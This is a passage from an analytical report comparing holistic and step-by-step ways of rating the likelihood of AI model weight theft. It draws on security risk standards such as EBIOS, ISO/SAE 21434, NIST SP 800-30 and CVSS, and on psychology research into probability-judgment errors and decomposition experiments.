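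In the four-stage weight-theft example, a margin of 0.1 at each stage produces a margin of 10.4 percentage points around the 11.2 percent estimate, giving a range from under 1 percent to 22 percent. The lower end could be raised to 5 percent, the product of the lowest stage values. If the experts were 95 percent sure of each stage's range and their errors were independent, they could be at least 81 percent sure of the overall range. Dorfhuber and colleagues could calculate their margins from simulated trials with known probabilities, but a panel rating weight theft has no such trials, so its margins would also be expert judgments.

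## How do security methods in use combine the steps of an attack?

Security teams in many industries already rate attack routes for which they have no reliable frequencies. Their methods let them judge a route as a whole or build its rating from parts, but few use the chain rule. Some rate the route by its hardest step, and others add points or look up the rating in a table.

### EBIOS Risk Manager

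*EBIOS Risk Manager* is a risk assessment method from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. A 2019 supplement offers express, standard and advanced ways of rating an operational scenario, which is the set of technical routes an attacker could take to an objective. Each route consists of elementary actions, such as sending a booby-trapped email. The rating assumes that the attacker tries the route, so it describes the chance of success rather than the chance of an attack.

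The express method uses holistic judgment. Analysts consider the attacker's motivation and resources and the target's exposure and weaknesses, then rate the whole scenario directly. They can also rate the scenario's overall probability of success and technical difficulty, then use a table to find the likelihood that corresponds to those two ratings.

In the standard method, analysts rate the attacker's probability of success at each elementary action. A 4 means more than 90 percent, a 3 more than 60 percent, a 2 more than 20 percent, a 1 less than 20 percent and a 0 less than 3 percent. They then work through the attack from start to finish and give each action a cumulative rating:

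cumulative rating = min(the action's own rating, the highest cumulative rating among the actions leading to it)

A route therefore gets the rating of its hardest action, and the scenario gets the rating of its easiest route.

In the guide's example, a competitor wants to steal research data from a vaccine maker. The attacker first does reconnaissance from open sources, rated 3, and can then get in with a phishing email, rated 4. The cumulative rating after the email is the lower of the two, 3. The attacker could also get in through an existing hidden channel, but its cumulative rating is only 2, and the calculation for the next action, exploring the internal network, uses the way in with the higher rating. That action is also rated 3, so the cumulative rating stays at 3. No later action on this route is rated below 3.

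| Route | Probability of success | Technical difficulty | Likelihood, advanced method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email or infected website, then movement through the network | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bribing a research employee | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bribing a cleaning contractor to plug in a booby-trapped USB stick | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The standard method uses only the first column of ratings, so it gives the scenario a 3, or "very likely". ANSSI justifies the rule as simple and quick, and adds that "probability" does not have its mathematical meaning here. If the percentages are read as actual probabilities, the rule tends to overstate the attacker's chance of success. The phishing route has three actions rated 3 and three rated 4. Multiplying the lower and upper ends of the percentage ranges for those ratings gives a chance of success between 16 and 73 percent, which spans ratings 1 to 3.

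ANSSI acknowledges that the rule overestimates success on long routes and suggests subtracting one level when a route has about ten steps in a row. One level may not be enough, because ten actions rated 3 would all succeed between 0.6 and 35 percent of the time, and the corrected rating of 2 fits only the upper part of that range. ANSSI also warns that the model assumes independent actions. But if the actions were independent, analysts should multiply their probabilities instead of taking the minimum.

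The advanced method adds a rating for the technical difficulty of each action. A route is rated as difficult as its hardest action, and a table combines that difficulty with the route's probability of success. The difficulty rating is meant to reflect what the attacker must invest, so that defenders can aim to make an attack not worth the effort. In the example, the scenario's rating drops from 3 to 2 because the route most likely to succeed is also the most difficult. All three routes now tie, so the ratings don't help the company decide which to block first.

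The guide also warns against mixing values from different routes at this point. Combining the best probability of success (3, from the phishing route) with the lowest difficulty (2, from the bribery routes) would give a likelihood of 3, which none of the three routes has.

The current edition, ANSSI's *Guide EBIOS RM* (2024), still lets analysts either rate the elementary actions and derive the overall likelihood from them, for example from the route that takes the attacker the least effort, or estimate the overall likelihood directly. ANSSI cautions that the direct estimate is less precise, but gives no figures to support this. A separate methods sheet, ANSSI's *Évaluer la vraisemblance des scénarios opérationnels*, keeps the minimum and maximum rules and the correction for long routes. It also says that ranking scenarios by judgment can be enough for simple studies, and recommends supporting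 ratings with evidence such as technical audits.

### Points for what an attack requires

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, break an attack down by what it demands of the attacker instead of by stage. Evaluators give points for time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity for access, and equipment. The sum is the attack potential, which is higher for harder attacks. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists five levels: basic (up to 9), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24), and beyond high (above 24).

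ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, adapts this scale to rate the feasibility of attack paths. It does not require any particular rating method, but an annex gives three examples, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare. The example based on attack potential uses these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
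| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A path's feasibility is high with up to 13 points, medium with 14 to 19, low with 20 to 24 and very low with 25 or more. The bands are narrow, so the exact points matter. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* lists 10 points for an attack of up to six months, while Breier and Hou list 17. Using 10 instead of 17 would reduce a path's total from 27 points to 20 and move it from very low feasibility to low.

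The annex's second example considers only how the attacker reaches the target. It rates a network attack as highly feasible and one that needs physical access as having very low feasibility. The third example multiplies four metrics from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Breier and Hou show that its formula cannot give a physical attack more than 0.91, and everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both examples therefore give every physical attack the lowest feasibility rating, whether the target is well protected or has an open port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet. Applied to weight theft, they would give a route that involves a break-in the lowest rating at any data center, even a poorly guarded one.

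The points method can distinguish such cases, but its result depends heavily on which attacker the analyst assumes. Breier and Hou rate an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to defeat a check on a vehicle's software.

| Attacker | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, unlimited access | 27 | Very low |
| Follows a published method, unlimited access | 11 | High |
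| Follows a published method, works in a repair shop | 15 | Medium |
| Follows a published method, brief unauthorized access | 21 | Low |

The hardware is the same in all four rows. Smart-card evaluators partly avoid the problem by rating the effort to develop an attack separately from the effort to repeat it. ISO/SAE 21434 and RAND's feasibility scores don't make that distinction.

### Two rules, two rankings

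Analysts who apply ISO/SAE 21434 also combine the steps of a path in different ways. In a worked example, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) takes the highest level of each factor across the steps, so a path that needs an expert at one step and a proficient attacker at another is rated as needing an expert overall. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) instead gives a path the score of its hardest step and a threat the score of its easiest path, as in the standard EBIOS method.

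An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two weight-theft routes each have two demanding stages, scored with the points above, and their other stages add no requirements.

| Stage | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First route, initial access | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| First route, exfiltration | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
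| Second route, initial access | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Second route, exfiltration | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Rating each route by its hardest step gives the first route 13 points (high feasibility) and the second 17 (medium), so the first is easier. Rating each route by the highest level of each factor across its steps raises the first to 1 + 6 + 3 + 10 + 4 = 24 points (low feasibility) and leaves the second at 17, which makes the second easier.

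The first route needs an expert, special equipment and a rare opportunity, but the hardest-step rule misses this combination because no single stage needs all three. Taking the highest level of each factor captures it. This method makes sense for expertise and equipment, which the attacker can reuse, but works less well for time. If one six-month stage has to follow another, the two would count as six months rather than twelve.

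Breier and Hou describe a way to compare some attack paths without choosing points. One path dominates another if it can do at least as much damage and requires no more of any factor. Any rating based on those factor levels must then treat the dominant path as at least as feasible. Neither route in the example dominates the other, since the first takes less time and the second needs less equipment.

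They also point out that rating an attack's feasibility as low means claiming that the defense is strong. Under their method, if a successful attack would do serious damage, that claim counts only after an evaluation or test supports it. An expert who calls exfiltration from a developer's data center nearly impossible makes the same kind of claim.

### Attempt and success in NIST SP 800-30

NIST SP 800-30, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to risk assessment, splits likelihood differently. Analysts assess each threat event, such as an attack on a particular system. If the event is hostile, they rate how likely an adversary is to attempt it and how likely the attempt is to cause harm, both on a scale from very low to very high. They then use a table to find the overall likelihood for that pair of ratings.

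The 2012 revision lets organizations replace the table with another rule, such as the higher of the two ratings, the lower, or a weighted average, on the grounds that the choice depends on an organization's attitude to risk. But the higher rating usually overestimates the probability of harm, because harm requires both an attempt and a success. If an attempt has a 50 percent chance of happening and would succeed half the time, the chance of harm is 25 percent, while taking the higher figure gives 50 percent.

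Multiplying RAND's scores for weight theft counts the attacker's willingness several times. A panel could avoid this by estimating once whether the attacker will try, then assuming an attempt when rating each stage. Rating every stage as a separate NIST threat event would again count willingness repeatedly.

### Do fixed sub-scores make raters agree?

ANSSI lists criteria for scoring each type of action to make the scoring more objective and reproducible. The largest body of evidence on whether such criteria achieve this comes from CVSS. In version 3.1, raters choose a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether the attack needs a user to do something, and a fixed formula turns the choices into a severity score from 0 to 10. Any disagreement between raters' scores therefore comes from their choices.

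*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 professional users of CVSS and found that they rated three of its metrics inconsistently, even for common types of flaw. One was the attack vector, which records whether an attacker can attack over a network or needs to be closer.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the scores that about 44,000 flaws received from both the US National Vulnerability Database and the companies and other bodies that register flaws. For 194 of the 266 bodies, or 73 percent, the score for the median flaw differed from the database's on at least one metric. Individual organizations were also inconsistent. Microsoft, for example, published two flaws with identical descriptions but scores that ranged from medium to critical.

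Some of this divergence is legitimate. A vendor may know things about its product that the database's analysts do not, and flaws with the same description can differ in ways the description omits. After consulting the organizations, Zhang and colleagues concluded that diverging is sometimes right. They also found that consistency has improved since 2025.

Two other studies from 2026 found closer agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people worked through two practice examples, then rated threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents, using 11 CVSS metrics and ten other factors. The severity bands calculated from their answers matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. But the bands are coarse, so raters can disagree on several factors and still reach the same band.

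The assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rated security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7 percent of the time. Two people choosing at random from four levels would be within one level 62.5 percent of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. Many of the disagreements concerned controls that were documented but not clearly enforced.

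If two experts had an independent 60 percent chance of agreeing on each of four stages, they would agree on all four about 13 percent of the time. Under the hardest-stage rule, a one-level disagreement about the hardest stage can change the rating of the whole route.

Training and clear definitions probably explain part of the better results, but none of these studies had a comparison group that rated the same cases holistically. They show that people can disagree about sub-scores as well as whole attacks, but not which they disagree about more. Agreement would not prove accuracy, since raters can share a mistake.

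The choice of scoring system can matter more than the choice of rater. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found almost no agreement beyond chance between CVSS and three other systems for ranking flaws. The low agreement is less worrying because the systems measure different things. CVSS rates severity, for example, while EPSS predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw.

### Leaf values in recent attack trees

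Recent work on attack trees has automated much of their construction and calculation, but the values at the leaves still come largely from judgment. In *STRIDESEA*, Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025) assessed a real online system for vaccination records. They organized its attack trees with STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six types of threat, and rated each leaf as low, moderate or high. They converted these ratings to probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which they chose as reasonable values for the three descriptions. They multiplied the probabilities at AND nodes and calculated the probability of at least one success at OR nodes.

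The results look more precise than the inputs. Jawad and colleagues report a 0.88 chance of tampering with the immunization records and a 0.99 chance of an attack that makes them unavailable. With the OR formula, the total also rises with every alternative an analyst adds. Ten independent attacks rated low would give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds, so a more thorough analyst can get a much higher figure for the same system.

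In their assessment of CoRReCt, Lanzinger and colleagues gave each OR node the highest value among its children. The leaf values come from an OWASP questionnaire with eight items, including the attacker's skill and motive, the opportunity, and the chance of detection. For one of the two machines the attacker must manipulate, the eight listed scores average 5.5, but the calculation uses 5.875. The error does not change the final risk band.

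Even with correct averages, multiplying the two machines' scores would still count the attacker's skill and motive twice, because each score already includes them. Multiplying RAND's scores would do the same. For intercepting network traffic, Lanzinger and colleagues assumed a likelihood of 1 out of 9, reasoning that the system's owner would prevent physical access. Checking the code took 526 manual steps in a proof program. Such work can establish which combinations of actions might succeed, but not how likely an attacker is to carry them out.

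## What errors does each method invite?

Both methods rely on human judgment, and people misjudge probabilities in ways that psychologists have studied since at least the 1970s. Most of the experiments used students and questions unrelated to security, so they are better evidence of an error's direction than of its size in a panel of specialists.

### Detail makes an event seem likelier

The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They described a fictional woman, Linda, as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice, then asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the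 second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging how well each answer matched the description.

Training in statistics reduced the error, but knowledge of the subject did not. When students rated the two statements on a nine-point scale, 82 percent of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition was to have them. On average, 91 percent ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

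Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to rating an attack. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The first group's average was 0.14 percent and the second's was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the two together.

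Some of the gap may be reasonable. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a way relations could break down that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low. Either way, the estimates depended on how much detail the question included.

Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that 80 percent or more of people make this error for some events and hardly anyone does for others. A causal link between the events seems to make the error more common. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a man in a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29 percent did. The steps of an attack are causally linked, so a well-told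 theft route is the kind of description that produces the error.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes a more general explanation, which is that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, so they can rate the same event differently when it is described differently. According to the theory, spelling out the ways an event could happen raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternatives lowers it. "Theft by an insider" and "theft by an engineer, a contractor or any other insider" describe the same event, but the theory predicts a higher rating for the second. A panel briefed by professional attackers could therefore rate a theft as more likely than a panel briefed by the company's defenders, even if the briefings agree on every fact. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the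 whole, and that the excess is smaller when they judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many of a hundred similar operations would succeed may therefore reduce the problem.

The effect can reverse when each possibility comes with its own small number. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) told participants that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Those who saw the risk divided among seven kinds of flea, at about 8 percent each, rated infection less likely on average. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the data and found that a small group who gave very low answers caused much of the difference. They then repeated the experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Those who mentioned the 58 percent showed no effect, while some of the others had averaged the seven figures instead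 of adding them. A panel given a list of routes rated at 5 to 10 percent each could make the same mistake, so whoever prepares the list should also calculate the total.

### People overrate chains and underrate alternatives

People also misjudge compound events presented without a story. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman describe three of these bets in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their 1974 survey of such errors.

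| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50 percent red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven tries, which reverses the true order of likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of one draw, 90 or 10 percent, and don't adjust it enough. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, as they would if they averaged the probabilities.

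Holistic judgment will tend to overrate a single theft route, which works only if every step succeeds, but it will tend to underestimate the chance that an attacker can steal the weights by some route, since any one is enough. If twelve independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of working, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one works. An expert who starts from 5 percent and adjusts upward is unlikely to get that far.

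Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured the error against known probabilities. Twenty-nine students watched draws from five boxes that held different proportions of solid and striped marbles, then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes. On average, they overestimated the chance of drawing a pair by 18 percentage points. After a second round of draws, their estimates for single boxes were more accurate, but they still overestimated the chance for pairs by 17 points.

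Most of the students whose answers were consistent enough to analyze seemed to average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. The model that best fitted their answers gives a weight of 0.8 to the lower probability and 0.2 to the higher. For events with chances of 50 and 80 percent, it predicts 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 56 percent, when the correct figure is 40. A weighted average can never be lower than the smaller number, so people who use it will always overrate a chain of steps if their estimates of the parts are right. But the students who averaged ranked the pairs about as well as those who multiplied, which suggests that a panel judging holistically could rate every route too high and still identify the easiest one.

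In a second experiment, some students could see their single-box estimates on the screen while they judged the pairs. They overestimated by an average of 8 points, compared with 20 for those who had to remember their estimates. But in the last round, 6 of the 20 who could see the numbers still rated a pair above one of its parts more than 90 percent of the time. Writing down the estimate for each stage therefore helps, but someone also has to multiply the estimates together.

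### What a holistic judgment can include

Suppose a security tester has taken part in 50 exercises against companies similar to the one being rated, and the testers reached their target in 15. The tester can start from 30 percent and adjust for what is unusual about this company. That figure already reflects the links between stages, the detours testers took when blocked, and the steps nobody would have thought to put in a diagram. A simple product of stage averages leaves all of this out. For the earlier class of strong and weak attackers, a count of past operations would give the right answer without anyone working out how the stages depend on one another.

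The stages may also be harder to judge than the whole. According to a review quoted in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, breaking a question down can make the answer less accurate if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people tire. The tester in the example knows how often exercises succeed but may never have considered how often an intruder with wide permissions goes on to reach a particular kind of storage.

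These advantages depend on having comparable cases, which are scarce for weight theft. An expert without such cases relies mainly on the story of the attack, and a convincing story produces the conjunction fallacy.

### Routes missing from the tree

An attack tree can only include routes someone thought of. The best-known evidence on whether people notice what a diagram omits is an experiment published in 1978 by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein and described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, mischief and "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

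Two more groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the six named branches. The instructions warned them that the listed branches were probably incomplete. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the removed branches' entire share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

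| Group and missing branches | "All other", full tree | "All other" if people had noticed the gap | "All other", actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The third column is based on estimates by people who saw the full tree, not on repair records. The students moved only 16 percent of the missing share to "all other problems" with the first reduced tree and 28 percent with the second. They spread the rest over the branches they could see. The mechanics moved 41 percent with the first reduced tree, so expertise appears to have helped, although Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gap as the students. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people),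 and they still moved less than half of the missing share.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) also found that people do not transfer the full probability of missing branches. They tested three explanations: the missing causes do not come to mind, people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Any of these could apply to a panel that receives its attack tree from a respected organization.

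The problem is often worse for theft, because an attack tree usually has no branch for unlisted routes and so gives them a probability of zero. In the earlier example, an attacker who tried both routes had an 18 percent chance of success. If there is also an unlisted, independent route with a 20 percent chance of success, the true figure for an attacker who tries all three is 34 percent. Such gaps are likely, since even RAND's list of attack vectors changed between 2024 and 2026. Leaving out a way to accomplish one stage has a similar effect, because it makes that stage look harder in every route that uses it.

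Omissions from a tree can also distort holistic ratings. In a follow-up study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a reduced tree also thought a car less likely to fail to start for any reason at all. An expert who studies an incomplete attack tree before giving an overall rating may therefore underrate the chance of theft because of the same missing branches that make the tree's estimate too low.

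### The multiple-stage fallacy

Another objection to decomposition concerns the stages the tree includes. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put the chance at about 75 percent, and Trump won the nomination.

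In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, used this forecast to illustrate a general way of making almost anything look improbable. He thought it usually involved three errors.

The most important error in decomposition is multiplying unconditional estimates. Silver's estimate for the last stages should have assumed that Trump had already won early contests and outlasted most of his rivals. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates. Knowing that each estimate should assume the earlier stages succeeded may not be enough to prevent this error, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. An expert who thinks a company's network is nearly impenetrable will find it hard to imagine how poor the company's other defenses would look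 after a break-in.

People are also reluctant to give a stage a high probability. Yudkowsky calculated that the market's figure required roughly a 90 percent chance of accumulating the delegates and then an 80 percent chance of winning the convention, which would have seemed overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. Someone who won't go above 70 percent, for example, can make any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Four stages at 70 percent give a total probability of 24 percent, and eight give 6 percent. Yudkowsky added that people who want a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

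The remaining error is to ignore other ways to reach a stage or skip it. Yudkowsky did not think this error mattered much in Silver's forecast, but it easily could in rating theft routes. If an intruder has a 50 percent chance of escalating privileges, but also a 30 percent chance that the first compromised account already has the necessary permissions, the chance of passing this stage is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent. A tree that always requires escalation would underestimate the route's chance of success by almost a quarter.

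### How strong is the objection?

One surprising result does not show that Silver's 2 percent was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy* makes this point and says the likely error was in the two 50 percent estimates for the final stages. As with the cash-machine figures, the total could have been right even if those stage estimates were wrong. If the last two stages had conditional chances of 90 and 80 percent, about 41 percent at each of the first four would still give 2 percent overall.

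Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to the name because it makes dividing an event into stages sound like a mistake. The three errors Yudkowsky describes lie in the stage estimates or the choice of stages, not in the chain rule. A critic who thinks a staged estimate is too low should therefore be able to say which stage is too low or which path is missing. Yudkowsky had also attacked the programmer Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Readers complained that he had not shown where the estimate went wrong. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), treated the three errors as a way of doing predictive modeling badly.

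One reader defended the criticism of Kaufman, whose model had about 30 steps. If the early steps all went well, the reader argued, it would probably be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would improve the odds of nearly all the later steps. Adjusting 30 numbers for that is daunting, because an expert has to keep more conditions in mind with every stage.

Whether people avoid high probabilities is less certain. Nilsson and colleagues' students did avoid them, giving an average of 83 percent to an event with a 95 percent chance and 24 percent to one with a 5 percent chance. But Slovic and colleagues report the opposite. They asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and the odds that their answer was right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 were right 73 percent of the time, and those given odds of a million to 1 were right 90 percent of the time.

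The way a question is put can also change the direction of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about 24 quantities, such as the distance between two cities. One group gave values that they thought the true figure had only a 10 percent chance of lying beyond. The true figure lay beyond them 24 percent of the time, so this group was too confident. Another group saw typical values from the first and estimated the probability that the true figure lay beyond them. Their estimates averaged 34 percent when the true rate was 26 percent, so they were too cautious. A panel that rates stages usually estimates probabilities directly, as the second group did, so this result gives some support to Yudkowsky. But the study of causes of death also asked for odds directly and found too much confidence.

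### How small errors compound

Rating an attacker's chance of success slightly too low at each stage, out of caution, can produce a large error for the whole route. Suppose the attacker's true chance of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones, is 95 percent, and an expert rates each at 85 percent.

| Number of stages | Route at 95% per stage | Route at 85% per stage |
|---|---|---|
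| 1 | 95% | 85% |
| 2 | 90% | 72% |
| 4 | 81% | 52% |
| 7 | 70% | 32% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% |

Suppose an expert gives each stage of an attack an 85 percent chance of success when the true chance is 95 percent. With seven stages, the expert would rate the route at 32 percent when it succeeds 70 percent of the time, turning an attack that deserves a 4 on RAND's scale into a 2. Each stage multiplies the ratio of the estimate to the true figure by 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, so the proportional error grows as analysts add stages. Experts who overestimate the attacker, saying 95 percent when the truth is 85, will rate a seven-stage route at 70 percent when it succeeds 32 percent of the time.

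A panel can check for this problem by splitting a stage in two and asking experts to rate each half. If they gave the whole stage 80 percent, their ratings for the halves should multiply to 80 percent, or about 89 percent each if the halves are equally hard. If they give each half 80 percent, the route's rating falls by a fifth only because the stage was split.

A tendency toward the middle can also raise the product, because it raises the estimates for unlikely stages. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance at each of four stages and an expert estimates 30 percent for each, the product is 0.8 percent, five times the true 0.16 percent. In routes with both easy and hard stages, the errors can offset each other. In a study by Nilsson and colleagues, four of the events that students judged had chances of 95, 95, 80 and 20 percent, much like a route with three weak defenses and one strong one.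 The students' average estimates were 83, 82, 71 and 32 percent. The product of those estimates is 15 percent, close to the true 14 percent.

Estimates drawn toward the middle distort comparisons between attackers. Capable states, which are likely to succeed at most stages, appear weaker than they are, and amateurs appear slightly stronger. Underrating states is the more serious error for a security standard, because putting their chance of success 30 or 40 percentage points too low could change which defenses a developer builds, while an amateur's chance is tiny either way.

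### When the errors cancel

Holistic judgment tends to overestimate a single route's chance of success, because people are drawn to a coherent story and don't lower their estimate enough for each additional step. Decomposition tends to underestimate it if the stages are fairly likely, since cautious stage estimates compound when multiplied and experts often forget to make each estimate conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. When the errors are opposite, the average of the two answers can be more accurate than either. If an expert rates the seven-stage route above at 85 percent as a whole and the product of the stage estimates is 32 percent, the average is about 58 percent, which is closer to the true 70 percent than either answer.

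The errors do not always have opposite signs, as a rough calculation from Nilsson and colleagues' first experiment shows. In the table below, the third column is the product of the students' average estimates for two single events. The fourth uses the 0.8 and 0.2 weights on the same estimates to approximate the answer people would give if asked about the pair as a whole.

| True chances of the two events | True chance of both | Product of estimates | Predicted holistic answer |
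|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | 76% | 59% | 73% |
| 95% and 50% | 48% | 44% | 59% |
| 80% and 20% | 16% | 23% | 40% |
| 50% and 20% | 10% | 17% | 36% |

Both methods underestimate the probability when both events are likely, and the holistic answer is closer. They overestimate it when one of the events is unlikely, and the product is then much closer. The errors have opposite signs only in the second row, where the average of the two answers, about 52 percent, is more accurate than the holistic answer but less accurate than the product. Security experts may behave differently from students judging marbles, and real routes have more than two stages. Still, the pattern is some reason to rely more on the product when a route contains a serious obstacle.

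Both methods tend to underestimate the total chance of theft across all routes. People underrate alternatives when they judge holistically, and a tree leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Treating related routes as independent raises the tree's total and may offset part of its error, but nothing similar corrects the holistic rating. If both methods give a low total, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe.

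## Have decomposed estimates been more accurate in experiments?

Researchers have tested decomposition since the 1970s, usually by asking some people a whole question and others its parts. It helped most when people estimated very large numbers they knew little about. Results are mixed for estimates of work times and probabilities, and decomposition showed no benefit in the experiment with human forecasters that most resembled multiplying estimates for the stages of an attack.

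### Unknown quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities. About half the students gave each answer directly. The rest answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers calculated the estimate from their answers. For example, to estimate how many students dropped out of high school in 1969, these students estimated the US population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of those who were in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out.

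Armstrong and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. This error ratio is 1 for a perfect answer, and if the true value is 10, it is 5 for estimates of both 2 and 50. Each cell below gives the median error ratio for direct estimates, then for decomposed ones. The three groups had about 50 students each, and the first group answered only three questions.

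| Quantity | True value | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | – | 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.4 / 1.2 |
| High school dropouts | 2.69 million | 5.3 / 2.2 | 5.4 / 2.3 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Rolls of Polaroid color film | 51 million | 21.1 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 7.0 | 5.1 / 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 1.8 billion | 103.2 / 2.1 | 18.0 / 7.4 | 9.0 / 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | – | 831.3 / 147.8 | 351.0 / 184.7 |

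Decomposition did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in one. It also prevented many of the largest errors. For tobacco, 64 percent of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the decomposed ones. Decomposition helped most on the questions that students found hardest, although even the decomposed answers for the postcards were typically wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

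The researchers chose the breakdowns themselves, picking parts that people were likely to know something about. In a side test, 11 students had to divide two of the problems on their own. They did worse on both than 11 students who received a ready-made breakdown, though the differences were not statistically significant.

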